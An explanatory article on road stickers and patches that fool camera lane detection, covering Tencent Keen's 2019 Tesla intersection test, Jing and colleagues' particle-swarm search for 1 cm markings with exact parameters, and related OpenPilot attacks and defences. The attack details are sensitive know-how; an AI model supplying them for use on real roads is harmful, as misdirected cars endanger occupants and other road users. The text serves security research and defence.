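# Road-surface stickers and patches that misdirect lane detection and steering

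## How does a camera keep a car in its lane, and what can a mark on the road change?

Automated lane centering is a driver-assistance function that steers a car continuously to keep it in the middle of its lane. Most cars that have it rely on a forward-facing camera. Software finds the painted lines in the camera's images, works out where the middle of the lane runs and turns the wheel to follow it. Because the steering depends on how the road surface looks, a mark on the asphalt can turn the car if the software misreads it. In 2019 Tencent Keen Security Lab, a security research group at the Chinese company Tencent, used stickers on the road to steer a Tesla toward the oncoming lane. Academic researchers later used printed patches that look like dirty road repairs.

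Lane centering has a similar name to two other functions. A lane departure warning only alerts the driver when the car nears or crosses a line. Lane keeping assistance steers, but only when the car approaches or crosses a lane line or road edge, according to *Clearing the Confusion* (2022), a glossary for car buyers by AAA, Consumer Reports, J.D. Power, the National Safety Council, PAVE and SAE. Lane centering steers all the time, which Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) call "continuous lateral control" in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*. A misread line might cause a false alert in a warning system, but in a car with lane centering it moves the target that the steering is following.

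Researchers use the names more loosely. In *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), Sato, Shen and colleagues used "lane keeping" for software that centres the car continuously. They called it "automated lane centering" in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), their fuller account of the same attack.

Nearly all the experiments concern one of two products. One is Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which combines a steering function called Autosteer with cruise control that follows the traffic ahead. Tesla's 2017 Model S manual described Autosteer as using cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors to steer by the lane markings and the vehicle directly in front. Keen Security Lab tested a software version from 2018. Tesla has since discontinued Autopilot in the US and Canada, according to Reuters' *Tesla Pivots to Full-Service Driving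 in US, Canada* (2026), and new Teslas there come standard with the cruise control but not Autosteer.

OpenPilot is open-source software from Comma.ai. It runs on a dashcam-like device that the owner mounts in an ordinary car, and it takes over from the car's own cruise control. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, count more than 300 supported vehicle models and over 10,000 users. Tesla's fleet is much larger. Academics use OpenPilot largely because they can read its code. Sato and colleagues chose it partly because it was the only production lane-centering system with public source code.

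### One frame, from lens to steering wheel

The figures below are for OpenPilot as Sato and colleagues tested it, mainly version 0.7.0 from December 2019. Other makers' figures will differ, but the order of steps is typical.

The software processes 20 frames a second, so a car travelling at 45 mph (about 72 km/h) covers roughly a metre between frames. The software first crops each frame to the road surface and its lane lines, then passes on an image 512 pixels wide and 256 high. Cropping removes most of the sky and roadside, which helps accuracy, but anything lying in the lane then takes up a sizeable share of the image.

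Next, a neural network detects the lane from the cropped image and 512 numbers carried over from the previous frame. Lane lines change little in a twentieth of a second, so carrying these numbers over steadies the result. The network outputs a left line, a right line and its own prediction of the driving path. For each, it gives a position and an uncertainty at 192 points spaced one metre apart, plus one confidence score for the whole line. The full output is 1,155 numbers per frame.

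The software then fits a smooth curve through each set of points. OpenPilot used a cubic polynomial,

y(x) = a + bx + cx² + dx³,

where x is the distance ahead of the car and y the sideways position. The coefficient a places the line beside the car, b gives its angle to the car's heading, and c and d describe how it curves. Four numbers have to stand for the whole line. A cluster of wrong points can therefore shift the fitted curve even along stretches where the network placed every point correctly.

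The system computes the desired path from the two curves. In the simplest design, this path is the midline, the average of the left and right curves at each distance. OpenPilot blends that midline with the network's own predicted path and weights the inputs by confidence, so a line detected with low confidence counts for less.

Lateral control turns the path into a steering angle. Two common methods are proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control and model predictive control (MPC). A PID controller sets the steering from the car's current error, the sum of its past errors and how fast the error is changing. MPC uses a simple mathematical model of the car to compare possible steering plans over the next few moments, picks the one that best follows the path within the car's physical limits, and repeats this when the next frame arrives. OpenPilot used MPC.

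In the last step, the software sends a command to the steering, but it can change the steering angle by at most 0.25° every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25° per camera frame. Sato and colleagues consider an attack in which one misread frame leads the controller to demand a 90° turn. Before the next frame arrives, the wheel has moved 1.25°, and at 45 mph the car has shifted sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. If that next frame is correct, nobody in the car will notice.

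Steering errors build up over consecutive misread frames. If the steering angle keeps growing at a constant rate, the car's heading changes roughly with the square of the elapsed time and its sideways displacement with the cube, so twenty wrong frames in a row move the car far more than twenty times as far sideways as one. Comma.ai's *Safety* documentation page states its steering limit as 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation for one metre of sideways movement. That is slow compared with a mechanical failure, but it may not be slow enough for a person to notice the drift and grab the wheel.

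Chen and colleagues describe a further safeguard in OpenPilot. The device that connects OpenPilot to the car blocks commands outside a preset range. Such limits stop a command that is too large or too abrupt, but they allow a moderate turn toward a lane that does not exist.

The camera then takes its next picture from the car's new position. Engineers call this a closed loop, and it keeps lane centering stable. If a gust pushes the car to the left, both lines appear further to the right in the image, the midline moves right with them, and the controller steers back. This works because the lines on the road stay where they are, but the loop doesn't correct errors in the detected lines themselves.

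### What Level 2 leaves to the driver

The engineering society SAE defines the levels of driving automation in its J3016 standard. SAE's chart (2021) lists lane centering or adaptive cruise control as an example of Level 1, and both working at the same time as an example of Level 2. Lane centering alone is therefore Level 1, though papers often call it Level 2 because cars usually offer the two together. At both levels the human is driving and must supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel.

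Drivers must watch for many situations that Level 2 systems may handle badly. SAE Update (2022) notes that few of these systems monitor traffic lights, and that they may fail to hold the lane on curves tighter than highways usually have, or to respond properly when another car cuts in. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* restricts Autosteer's intended use to controlled-access highways with a fully attentive driver who keeps both hands on the wheel. It also warns that Autosteer is "particularly unlikely to operate as intended" where markings are worn, where old markings remain visible, or where the surface has pavement seams or other high-contrast lines. Tesla's 2018 Model 3 manual already included the warning about seams. Comma.ai's *Limitations* lists tar marks, shadows, road cracks and "other road imperfections", and Polestar lists joints or repairs to the road surface.

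These lists are relevant to a disagreement about what the attacks prove. Sato and colleagues criticise the Tencent experiment for placing its stickers where there were no lane lines, since lane centering is not designed for those conditions. Their own patches lie on normally marked roads, and they say that no popular system excludes roads with dirty patches. Their criticism is fair, but their claim about exclusions holds only if read narrowly. Tesla was already warning about seams and high-contrast lines two years before their paper, and Comma.ai's present wording would cover almost any blemish. Even so, a driver can decide to stay on highways but can hardly switch the function off for every crack, so such a broad condition does more to assign responsibility than to describe where the system works.

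In *Safety*, Comma.ai calls an alert driver "necessary, but not sufficient" and sets two requirements for the design. The driver must be able to retake control at any moment with the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must never change course too quickly for the driver to react safely. An attack that moves the car out of its lane faster than a person can respond would violate the second requirement without breaking into any computer.

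### Adversarial examples

An ordinary seam or shadow can confuse lane detection by accident. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a neural network give a wrong output, usually in a way that a human would overlook or consider harmless. Sato and colleagues cite Szegedy and colleagues (2013) and Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) for the basic finding. Early researchers altered digital image files. Later researchers put stickers on real traffic signs, which is harder because the alteration still has to work after printing, in changing light and as the camera moves.

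How an attacker designs the alteration depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its internal parameters. They can therefore compute the gradient, a list of how much the output would change for a small change in each pixel, and adjust the pixels step by step in the most damaging direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only feed in images and observe the outputs, so they have to find a harmful change by repeated trial, which usually takes many more attempts.

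Sato and colleagues assume that the attacker has white-box access, which sounds like a lot to grant. They argue that anyone can buy or rent the same model of car and reverse-engineer it, as Tencent did with Autopilot, and that OpenPilot's code is public anyway. This defence is reasonable for a determined group with time and money, but less applicable to a casual vandal.

A lane detector also differs from a traffic-sign classifier in its output, which is the shape and position of lines rather than a category. The attacker therefore tries to make it misplace or distort the lines, not mistake one category for another.

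### Missing, bent and false lines

This example uses a straight road with one 3.6 m lane in each direction and traffic keeping to the right. The car is in the middle of its lane, with the centre line 1.8 m to its left and the edge line 1.8 m to its right. The detected midline runs straight ahead, so the controller does not turn the wheel. Sato and colleagues calculate that a typical car leaves a lane of this width once it has moved 0.735 m sideways. The simplified geometry below ignores the confidence weights and the time the wheel needs to turn.

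An attacker could try to make the software miss a real line, such as the centre line. If the software then accepts the far edge of the oncoming lane as its left boundary, the apparent lane is 7.2 m wide and its middle lies on the real centre line, so the car moves 1.8 m to the left, half into the oncoming lane. But the software might instead keep the car straight by using the edge line and information from earlier frames, or it might hand control back to the driver. Because the outcome depends on how the designers handle missing information, hiding a line is an unreliable way to send a car in a chosen direction.

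Bending a real lane gives the attacker more control. The software still detects both lines and places them correctly beside the car, but shows them curving away further ahead. If it detects a straight lane as a left bend that follows y = 0.001x², where x is the distance ahead and y the sideways shift in metres, the detected midline is 0.4 m to the left of the true one at 20 m ahead and 1.6 m at 40 m. The bend has a radius of about 500 m, which is not unusual for a road, and the controller steers into it as it would into any other. If the detector reports the same bend in every frame, the car passes the 0.735 m mark after about 27 m, or about 1.35 seconds at 45 mph. The driver still sees straight lane lines. The dirty road patch is designed to cause this error. The attack works only while the false bend persists, because once the software detects the lane correctly again, the car appears left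 of centre and the controller steers it back.

The remaining possibility is a false line, which a fake-lane attack tries to create. If the software mistakes a mark 0.6 m inside the edge line for the right-hand boundary but still detects the real centre line, the midline moves left by half that distance, 0.3 m. The car ends up off-centre but inside its lane. A false line that slants across the lane has a larger effect, because the midpoint shifts further with every metre the car advances. If there are real lines nearby, the network may well follow those instead. Keen Security Lab laid its stickers on a stretch of road where the real paint was missing, so the network had no real lines to follow there.

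## What did Tencent Keen Security Lab show on a Tesla in 2019?

In March 2019, Tencent Keen Security Lab announced that it had used stickers on the road to lead a Tesla into the oncoming lane. Its white paper, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), covers several experiments on one car, a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware version 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1.

The lab had published remote attacks on the Tesla Model S and Model X in 2016 and 2017, and at the Black Hat security conference in 2018 it presented a way to break into the Autopilot computer remotely. Two of the lab's 2019 demonstrations did not involve lanes. In one, a computer-generated pattern on a television screen in front of the car switched on the wipers although the windscreen was dry. In the other, the researchers took over the Autopilot computer and steered the car with a wireless gamepad.

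In the lane experiments, the laboratory tried to make Autopilot miss a real lane line and, separately, detect one that did not exist. Only the false line is known to have changed the car's path.

### What the researchers used root access for

The researchers had root access to the Autopilot computer, which gave them full control over its operating system. They got it through a software flaw that Tesla fixed later in 2018, in firmware version 2018.24.

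With this access they could read the lane detection software and work out its steps. A single large neural network handled most of the camera processing, including lane detection. It output lanes as an image-like array, 640 values wide and 416 high, in which high values marked where it detected a lane line. Tesla's software then used a virtual grid to search this output for lines and added control points that described each line as a curve. It discarded lines it classified as false and identified the type of each remaining line. The results went into a virtual map of the car's surroundings, which the steering controller used.

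Root access also let the researchers test changes to a road's appearance without placing anything on a real road. They intercepted a camera image just before the network processed it, replaced it with an edited copy and read the resulting lane output. These were black-box attacks because they relied only on the inputs and outputs, although the researchers had to break into the car's computer to see them.

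Tencent Keen Security Lab states that the lane attacks do not require root access to the target car. The stickers affect the software through the camera, like any other mark on the road. An attacker who wanted to test edited pictures as the lab did would have to break into one car, which could be their own, but not into any others. Tesla's 2018 security fix therefore kept intruders out of the computer but did not protect against the stickers.

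### Losing a real line

The laboratory first tried to make Autopilot miss a real lane line. It ruled out blinding the camera or covering the line because any camera system would then fail, and the laboratory would learn nothing about the software. It wanted a small change near the line that a driver would overlook.

The researchers began by editing camera pictures. They altered only the lane line and the area around it, because most of a picture doesn't affect lane detection. To find that area, they added blank rows to the top and bottom of the lane output and doubled its size, so that it matched the 1280 by 960 camera picture pixel for pixel. Optimisation algorithms then repeatedly changed the selected pixels, looking for the smallest alteration that made the line vanish from the output. The researchers also accounted for perspective, because a pattern lying flat on the road looks different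 to a camera from the same pattern on a screen.

Heavy noise over the left line made it disappear from the software's output. With lighter noise, the software detected the line almost as well as before. Patches around the line also made it disappear. Because patches are easier to reproduce on asphalt than noise in individual pixels, the researchers copied the patches onto a real road. The car's center display, which draws the lane lines Autopilot has detected, then showed only the right-hand line.

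The attack worked, but the researchers thought a driver would notice even these patches, which were the smallest change they had made. They concluded that Tesla's lane detection was robust and that an attacker would struggle to use unobtrusive markings to disable it on a moving car.

The laboratory did not report the car's speed, the number of attempts or whether the steering reacted at all. Its evidence is what the display showed, and a missing line would not necessarily have made the car turn. The conclusion about robustness is also limited. The laboratory failed to find an inconspicuous pattern with the algorithms it tried, but that does not show that none exists.

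### Following a false line

The software was so good at finding damaged lines that the researchers then asked whether it would also find a line in a few marks that a driver would ignore.

The researchers added three tiny squares to the road surface in a camera picture, and the software detected a lane line there with high confidence. They seem to have placed the squares by hand, since the white paper mentions no optimisation for this step. They had thought the patches from their earlier automated search were too obvious. The simpler approach led to the marks that eventually turned the car.

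Next, the researchers stuck what they call "some small stickers" on the ground at an intersection. The laboratory does not give their number, size or spacing. Press reports that mention three stickers on the road, such as Futurism's, give the number of squares in the edited picture. The laboratory calls the markings inconspicuous and had to circle them in red in its photograph from inside the car, which is some evidence that they were hard to see. The researchers did not test whether drivers noticed them.

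The car entered the intersection with Autosteer on. Lane lines stop at an intersection and resume on the far side, and the stickers were in the gap. According to the laboratory, the software identified the stickers as a continuation of the line on the car's right. They led to the left, and the car followed them. Halfway across, the software detected the painted lines again, but the line that should have been on the car's left was now on its right. The software treated that line as the right-hand boundary, and the car drove into the oncoming lane.

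Once the car was in the oncoming lane, real markings could keep it there without the stickers. When an attack only makes the lane appear to bend, the error ends once the software detects the real lines again. At the intersection the error lasted because an oncoming lane also has a boundary on each side, and a system that centres the car between two lines can hold it there as steadily as in the correct lane. On a road with 3.6 m lanes, like the example in the previous section, the stickers would have to shift the car by about one lane width before the ordinary feedback loop kept it in the oncoming lane.

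The laboratory did not report the car's speed, the number of trials, how far the car moved sideways, or how often, if ever, it ignored the stickers. *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports a speed of about 40 km/h for a similar crossroads test with the same car model and software version, but the 2019 test may have used a different speed.

The white paper gives the test site just as vaguely, only as an intersection. It describes the conditions as ordinary, without strong light, rain, snow, sand or dust. GearBrain's *Hackers trick Tesla Autopilot to swerve into opposite lane using white stickers* calls the test a "closed-road demonstration", which would have been the sensible way to do it. But GearBrain is a weak source for the location, because it also writes that the stickers changed the shape of existing road markings, which does not match the laboratory's account.

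One success shows that the attack was possible, but without a count of attempts, nobody can tell how often it would have worked at this intersection.

### Why the software accepted the stickers

The laboratory failed to hide a real lane line discreetly. Its researchers suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many images of broken and partly covered lines, because these are common on roads and the system has to keep track of the lane when it meets them. The network would then have learned to detect lanes from faint or incomplete markings, so a few small marks in a row could be enough for it to detect a line.

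A detector that requires more evidence before it reports a line will make fewer false detections but miss more worn paint, and training cannot entirely remove this trade-off. Drivers meet worn paint far more often than stickers placed by an attacker, so a designer has good reason to err toward detecting too many lines.

Many retellings dropped the word "suspect". Futurism stated as fact that Tesla's engineers had trained the system to recognise broken and fading lines. The laboratory could not check this because it had the network but not the images Tesla had trained it on. The explanation is plausible, but a network might also learn to join separate marks into one line without seeing damaged lines in training. Many lane lines are dashed even on a newly painted road, and any lane detector has to join the dashes.

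The researchers also blamed the way the car used the detected line. They concluded that Autosteer's decision had depended only on lane detection from camera images. They argued that a car driving itself on ordinary roads must be able to recognise an oncoming lane, and that this one should have ignored the false line if it had detected where the line led. Tesla's software filtered out lines it classified as false and checked certain measurements before adding a line to its map, but the stickers passed whatever checks applied to them.

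This criticism seems right about the outcome, but its explanation of the cause is less certain. The laboratory treated the controller as a black box and inferred its behaviour from what the car did at one intersection. Tesla said Autosteer also steered by the vehicle in front, but the white paper describes no test with a car ahead. A leading car that drove straight across might or might not have kept the Tesla on course.

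### How others judged the result

Tesla replied publicly that the laboratory had altered the car's surroundings and that a driver can override Autopilot at any time. According to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, Keen's report did not qualify for a payment under Tesla's programme for rewarding people who find flaws, but a Tesla spokesperson praised the effort and skill behind it. The South China Morning Post reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called it "Solid work by Keen, as usual".

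Enrique Dans, a professor of information systems at IE Business School, sided with Tesla. He told FreightWaves that the laboratory had not found a bug but had deliberately modified a road, which he compared to a booby trap. He said it would be very hard to decide where protection against such interference should stop. The comparison is partly fair, since people can also cause crashes with oil or nails, and nobody calls the tyres defective. But the stickers exploited a weakness in the software, even though someone had to place them. They would not affect a car whose driver was steering, whereas oil and nails endanger every passing car.

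MIT Technology Review grouped the result with other adversarial attacks, including earlier work in which stickers made a driving system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The fake-lane attack is unusual among adversarial attacks because a row of short marks on asphalt does look a little like a dashed line, while in many adversarial examples the altered pattern looks nothing like the network's output. A person might briefly make the same mistake before noticing where the rest of the road goes.

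Sato and colleagues described the Tencent work as the only earlier study of adversarial attacks on a production lane-centering system, but noted that its stickers lay where the road had no lane lines. They also criticised the laboratory for not generating the markings systematically. That criticism holds for the stickers that turned the car, but not for the patches that hid a real line, which the laboratory generated with an automated search.

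Because lane lines were missing at the intersection, the test does not show whether the software would follow a false line over a real one a metre or two away. The laboratory's other experiment gives reason to doubt that it would, because the software kept detecting a real line under moderate interference. Tesla now intends Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which do not have intersections like this one.

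The intersection was outside Autosteer's intended conditions, but the software did not stop or hand over control, and it kept steering after the lane lines had ended. The demonstration also showed that marks on the asphalt could change the path of a production car without anyone tampering with the attacked car. An experiment that only produces a wrong line in an image does not show whether the controller would act on it.

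Jing and colleagues, several of whom worked at Keen, later called their own study the first investigation of the lane detection module in a real vehicle and did not discuss the 2019 report in their review of earlier work. *PaniCar* (2025), a paper on how emergency vehicle lights affect driver assistance, cites the 2019 report. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) rates drawn or stuck-on lines as less effective than the dirty road patch but a more severe threat, because they are much easier to put down. The researchers base this comparison on their own experience and give no success rates to support it.

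## How were fainter fake lane markings found automatically?

The researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab seem to have picked their 2019 stickers by hand. At USENIX Security in 2021, Jing and colleagues presented a method for choosing the marking by computer. They wanted one that Autopilot would detect as a lane line but a driver would overlook. Testing stickers on a road is slow, and there are too many possible shapes and positions to try them all.

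They used the same car model and software version as in 2019 and again treated the lane detection as a black box. They located the camera image and the lane image in the memory of the car's graphics processor. Then, as before, they fed edited camera images to the network and read the lane image it produced.

### Describing a marking with eight numbers

A computer allowed to alter any pixel could find a pattern that nobody can reproduce on asphalt, so Jing and colleagues described the markings with eight numbers, most of which a person could measure on the road. Five are distances: the marking's length and width, how far ahead of the camera it begins, how far it lies to the left or right, and the gap to the next marking if there is one. The other three are the number of markings, their rotation angle θ, and ΔG, the amount by which the marking brightens the pixels it covers, on a scale from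 0 to 255. The researchers only made pixels brighter because lane lines are lighter than the road.

To edit a picture, they had to know which pixels a marking on the road would cover. They used the pinhole camera model, which treats the camera as a single point that all the light passes through. If a point on the road lies a distance X to the side of the camera, Y above it (negative for the road, which is below) and Z ahead of it, it appears in the picture at column u and row v:

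u = F_x · X/Z + c_x

v = c_y − F_y · Y/Z

Here c_x and c_y mark the centre of the picture, and F_x and F_y are the focal length in pixels, which the researchers measured by calibrating the camera. They also corrected for lens distortion. Dividing by Z makes distant things small. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.4 m above the road (both invented for this example), a marking 1 cm wide and 1 m long that begins 13 m ahead is less than one pixel wide and about eight pixels high in a picture of more than 1.2 million pixels.

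The researchers fixed two of the eight numbers for the search. One was the number of markings, because it has to be a whole number while the other values change continuously, and searching over both kinds together is much harder. The other was the angle, because it depends on where an attacker wants the car to go. With a single marking, the gap has no meaning, which left five numbers for the computer to find.

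### Scoring a marking

The computer also needed a way to tell a good marking from a bad one. Jing and colleagues gave each marking x a score,

S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_perturb(x).

V_lane measures the strength of the false line. Each pixel's value in the lane image is the network's confidence that a line runs there, and V_lane is the sum of these values over the pixels of the false line. V_perturb measures how visible the marking is. It is the number of pixels the marking covers multiplied by ΔG. If the software detects no line, the score is zero.

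A faint marking can score higher than a bright one even if it produces a weaker false line. In an invented example, a bright marking covers 200 pixels and brightens each by 100, so V_perturb is 20,000. If the false line adds up to 60,000, dividing that by V_perturb gives a score of 3. A faint marking covers 50 pixels and brightens each by 12, so V_perturb is only 600. Its false line adds up to 30,000, half as much, but its score is 50.

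Dimming the faint marking further, from 12 to 8, lowers V_perturb to 400. If the false line weakens to 24,000, the score still rises to 60. So a higher score can come with a weaker false line, and the formula has no term for whether the line is strong enough for the car to follow.

V_perturb is also only a rough measure of what a driver notices. A strip 12 grey levels brighter than its surroundings gets the same value on smooth concrete as on speckled asphalt, although a person would probably spot it sooner on the concrete. Human and machine vision are hard to relate for ordinary road paint too. *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques* (Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of lines on a German motorway, where the standard measure of daytime visibility did not reliably predict how well a camera could pick them out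 by day. *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness* (Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues, 2024) calls the difference between the needs of vehicle systems and those of the human eye "somewhat unknown". Jing and colleagues did not ask drivers what they saw, so their claims that people would hardly notice the markings rest on V_perturb and their own photographs.

### How the search works

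The method that did best was particle swarm optimisation. It starts with a group of random candidates, here 30 markings, and treats each as a particle moving through the space of possible values. After every round the computer scores all the particles and updates the velocity v of each one:

v_new = w·v + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

The particle's current position is x, p is the best position it has found so far, and g is the best position that any particle has found. The constant w sets how much of its old velocity the particle keeps. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the pulls toward p and g, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers that keep the particles from all taking the same route. Jing and colleagues used w = 0.3 and c₁ = c₂ = 1.

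Suppose a particle's width is 6 cm and was changing by −1 cm per round. Its own best width is 5 cm, the group's best is 2 cm, and both random numbers are 0.5. The new velocity is −0.3 − 0.5 − 2.0 = −2.8 cm per round, so the width becomes 3.2 cm. The search updates the other four numbers the same way at the same time, and no step requires knowledge of the network's internals.

The researchers compared five such methods on one picture, each with 30 candidates and 30 rounds.

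| Method | How a candidate moves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | Toward its own best and the group's best | Highest scores |
| Beetle swarm | Combines particle swarm with beetle antennae search | Fast, with high scores, but below particle swarm |
| Artificial bee colony | Random tries near good candidates; abandons spots that stop improving | Settled fastest, but on much lower scores |
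| Beetle antennae | Tests two opposite points and steps toward the better one | Slower than the two swarm methods, with lower scores |
| Simulated annealing | Random nearby steps; accepts some worse ones, fewer as time goes on | Slower than the two swarm methods, with lower scores |

Jing and colleagues also averaged the scores of the ten best markings from each method, to make sure a high score was not a single lucky find, and particle swarm again came first. The ranking comes from one picture and might change on another. The ranking matters little for security, since all five methods found markings that produced a false line.

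The researchers also tried the obvious alternative to the swarm, which was to start with a large marking and shrink it. They fixed the brightness and sideways position and began with a strip 20 cm wide and 3 m long, which scored 24. They cut the width one centimetre at a time, then the length, and then moved the strip through 10 m of road in one-centimetre steps. This method reached a score of 369 after 1,262 runs of the network, while the swarm reached 450 in 87 runs.

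The fifteenfold saving is partly due to the small steps in the other search, which used about a thousand runs to test every centimetre of distance. Larger steps would have avoided most of those runs. The swarm's higher score is better evidence in its favour, because the best length depends on the width and distance, and a search that fixes one value at a time can't go back and adjust the length.

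The shrinking test also shows the score's weakness. Reducing the marking's width from 20 cm to 1 cm only tripled the score, even though the marking covered a small fraction of its former pixels, so the false line must have become much weaker too.

### Five scenes and a marking one centimetre wide

In one of the best results, the software detected no line in a picture of bare ground. After the computer added a strip 1 cm wide and 92 cm long, 12 grey levels brighter than the ground, a clear line appeared in the lane image. The motorway lines that Biermeier and colleagues measured were much wider, at 15 cm where dashed and 30 cm where solid.

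Jing and colleagues then repeated the search on four more pictures from the car's camera. These are the best single, unrotated markings for all five scenes:

| Scene | Score | Width | Length | ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, bright ground, no distracting objects | 579 | 1 cm | 117 cm | 12 |
| Clean, bright ground, distracting objects in view | 177 | 5 cm | 59 cm | 28 |
| The same surroundings in darker light | 315 | 3 cm | 72 cm | 12 |
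| Underground garage, clean floor, dim light | 563 | 1 cm | 133 cm | 7 |
| Corner with dirty, bright ground, distracting objects in view | 108 | 1 cm | 83 cm | 25 |

All five markings are much longer than they are wide, as lane lines are. The researchers attribute the two high scores to clean ground, where a small change stands out. On dirty ground, a marking has to be brighter to stand out from the stains. That makes sense, but the pictures do not isolate the effect of dirt. The researchers also describe the ground in the second and third scenes as clean, though elsewhere the paper groups the second scene with the dirty ones, and both scored far lower than the first. The two highest-scoring scenes were also the only ones without distracting objects, so those objects could explain as much of the difference as dirt does.

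Three of the five markings are exactly 1 cm wide, which was also the narrowest width in the shrinking test. The search may well have reached a lower limit there, in which case the 1 cm width reflects the search settings more than the network's behavior.

The researchers also ran a separate search for every combination of one to five markings and angles up to 30° on either side, two settings they had previously fixed. The number of markings made little difference, but slanting them lowered the average score. On the left side, it fell from 466 for straight markings to 268 at 30°, and on the right from 293 to 177. This works against the attacker, because slanting false lines push a car further off course than parallel ones but were harder to keep faint.

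### From pictures to asphalt

For the road tests, the car took a picture at the test site, which the researchers do not name. The swarm found the best marking for that picture, and the researchers stuck it to the ground. The marking was either one 1.5 m strip or two 0.4 m strips placed 0.7 m apart, all 1 cm wide. The researchers drove toward it from 15 m away to 3 m away, recorded 60 lane images on the way, and repeated the drive in bright and dark conditions.

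The software detected the single straight strip over the whole approach, most strongly between 12 m and 5 m. The pair produced its strongest line only between 7 m and 5 m. Turning the strips by 15° or 30° clearly weakened the false line, as it had in the edited pictures. The single strip fooled the software about equally well in light and darkness, while the pair produced a stronger line in the dark at 7 m and beyond.

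These strips were plain white stickers, as narrow as the optimised marking from the computer search but much brighter. They stand out by far more than 12 grey levels. The researchers used them because they could not control brightness precisely on a real road, where it depends on the light and the sticker's texture. The road test shows that a white strip 1 cm wide can produce a false line on real ground, but a strip barely lighter than the asphalt remains untested.

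The researchers also tested Autosteer at a crossroads, at around 40 km/h and with nobody touching the controls. The car began to swerve just before the junction. As in the 2019 demonstration, it followed the stickers through the gap in the painted lines, then treated the centre line as the right-hand edge of its lane. It ended up 5.1 m from its correct course and kept going in the oncoming lane. Jing and colleagues do not give the stickers' size or angle, or the number of runs, so the success rate is again unknown.

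They argue that a driver could not have intervened in time, because they calculate that the car needed only 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 m sideways, while drivers take 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to react to something unexpected. But 0.918 seconds is too short for a car that starts out going straight ahead. It would need a sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s², which is more than gravity and more than ordinary tyres can supply. The figure fits a car that already points 30° to the left and drives in a straight line at 40 km/h, since it would cover 10.2 m in that time, 5.1 m of it sideways. If that is where the number comes from, it leaves out the time the car spent turning, which is when a driver would first notice something.

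Tesla confirmed to the researchers that the attack could change the car's behaviour with Autosteer on. It stressed that drivers must pay full attention and mentioned no plan for a fix.

### Was the software too sensitive?

*Too Good to Be Safe* attributes the false detections to a network so sensitive that it identified scraps as lane lines, rather than to a weak network.

The search shows that very little was enough to trigger a detection, but the study lacks the comparisons needed to call the software "too sensitive". The researchers did not count how often seams, cracks or tar produced false lines on ordinary drives, and they left tests of other driving systems for later. In all five pictures, the software had detected no line on the side where they then added the marking, so the search, like the 2019 test, does not show whether a false line would override real paint.

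Later work suggests that the weakness is not limited to one Tesla version. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack that shapes patches of sunlight inside a shadow until lane detectors detect them as markings. It finds the shapes with a genetic algorithm, which creates new candidates from the best earlier ones. The attack worked on three research networks, and a car with a Comma 3X device left its lane in a road test. However, this attack works for a different reason, because it exploits a processing step that removes shadows from the picture.

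A detector that was harder to trigger would also miss more worn paint, which lane-keeping systems already struggle with. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, collected cases in which production cars strayed more than 0.25 m from the lane centre or the steering function switched off. The main factors were faded lines, low contrast between line and pavement, and sharp curves. In one case, with white lines on pale pavement, the car drifted 0.4 m to the right and then 0.8 m to the left, where a large truck was passing, and the driver had to take over.

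*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of confidence by running OpenPilot's vision model as a second lane detector in 13 production car models on difficult drives. The vision model's confidence was low 13% of the time on faded lines and 8% on clear ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for speed, traffic and other conditions. When confidence was low but the dashboard still showed the lane as detected, and the driver was not steering, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the display and the vision model agreed. A less sensitive detector would probably make this situation more common.

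Brightness is also a poor way to separate the crafted markings from real paint. Burghardt (2024), in *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, measured the contrast of real lines as the difference between line and road brightness divided by the sum of the two. At night in good conditions it was above 0.5, but in rain or on wet roads it fell below 0.1, and driver-assistance systems failed to recognise lanes where contrast was very low. On ground with a grey level of 100, the five markings from the computer search would have contrasts between 0.03 and 0.12. The comparison is rough because grey levels in a processed picture differ from measured brightness, but a threshold that rejects most of these markings would probably also reject much wet paint.

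Width looks more promising, because a faded line is usually still 15 cm wide and a 1 cm strip is too narrow to be a lane line, however bright it is. Jing and colleagues propose that the software reject lines that are much smaller than normal or that turn too sharply. The width check would be less clear-cut in practice, since paint can wear down to narrow remnants and a distant line covers only a few pixels. An attacker could also use wider stickers, but drivers would be more likely to see them.

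They also suggest adding pictures of crafted markings to the training data, so that the network learns to ignore them. This could bring back the original problem, because a network that has learned to ignore faint strips might well ignore the last traces of a real line. Nobody has shown this for lane detectors, but *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that networks hardened against small changes in images of handwritten digits stopped responding to changes that turned one digit into another.

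They also propose warning the driver and handing over control when a detected line looks abnormal. Current displays give little reason to trust such warnings. Yang and colleagues estimate that the dashboard reported a lost lane in only 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to see, and that only 30% of its reports came at such moments. Honda's display caught 79%, so the others could do better. However, these displays report missing lines, so a false line that the software detects with confidence would appear as a normal lane.

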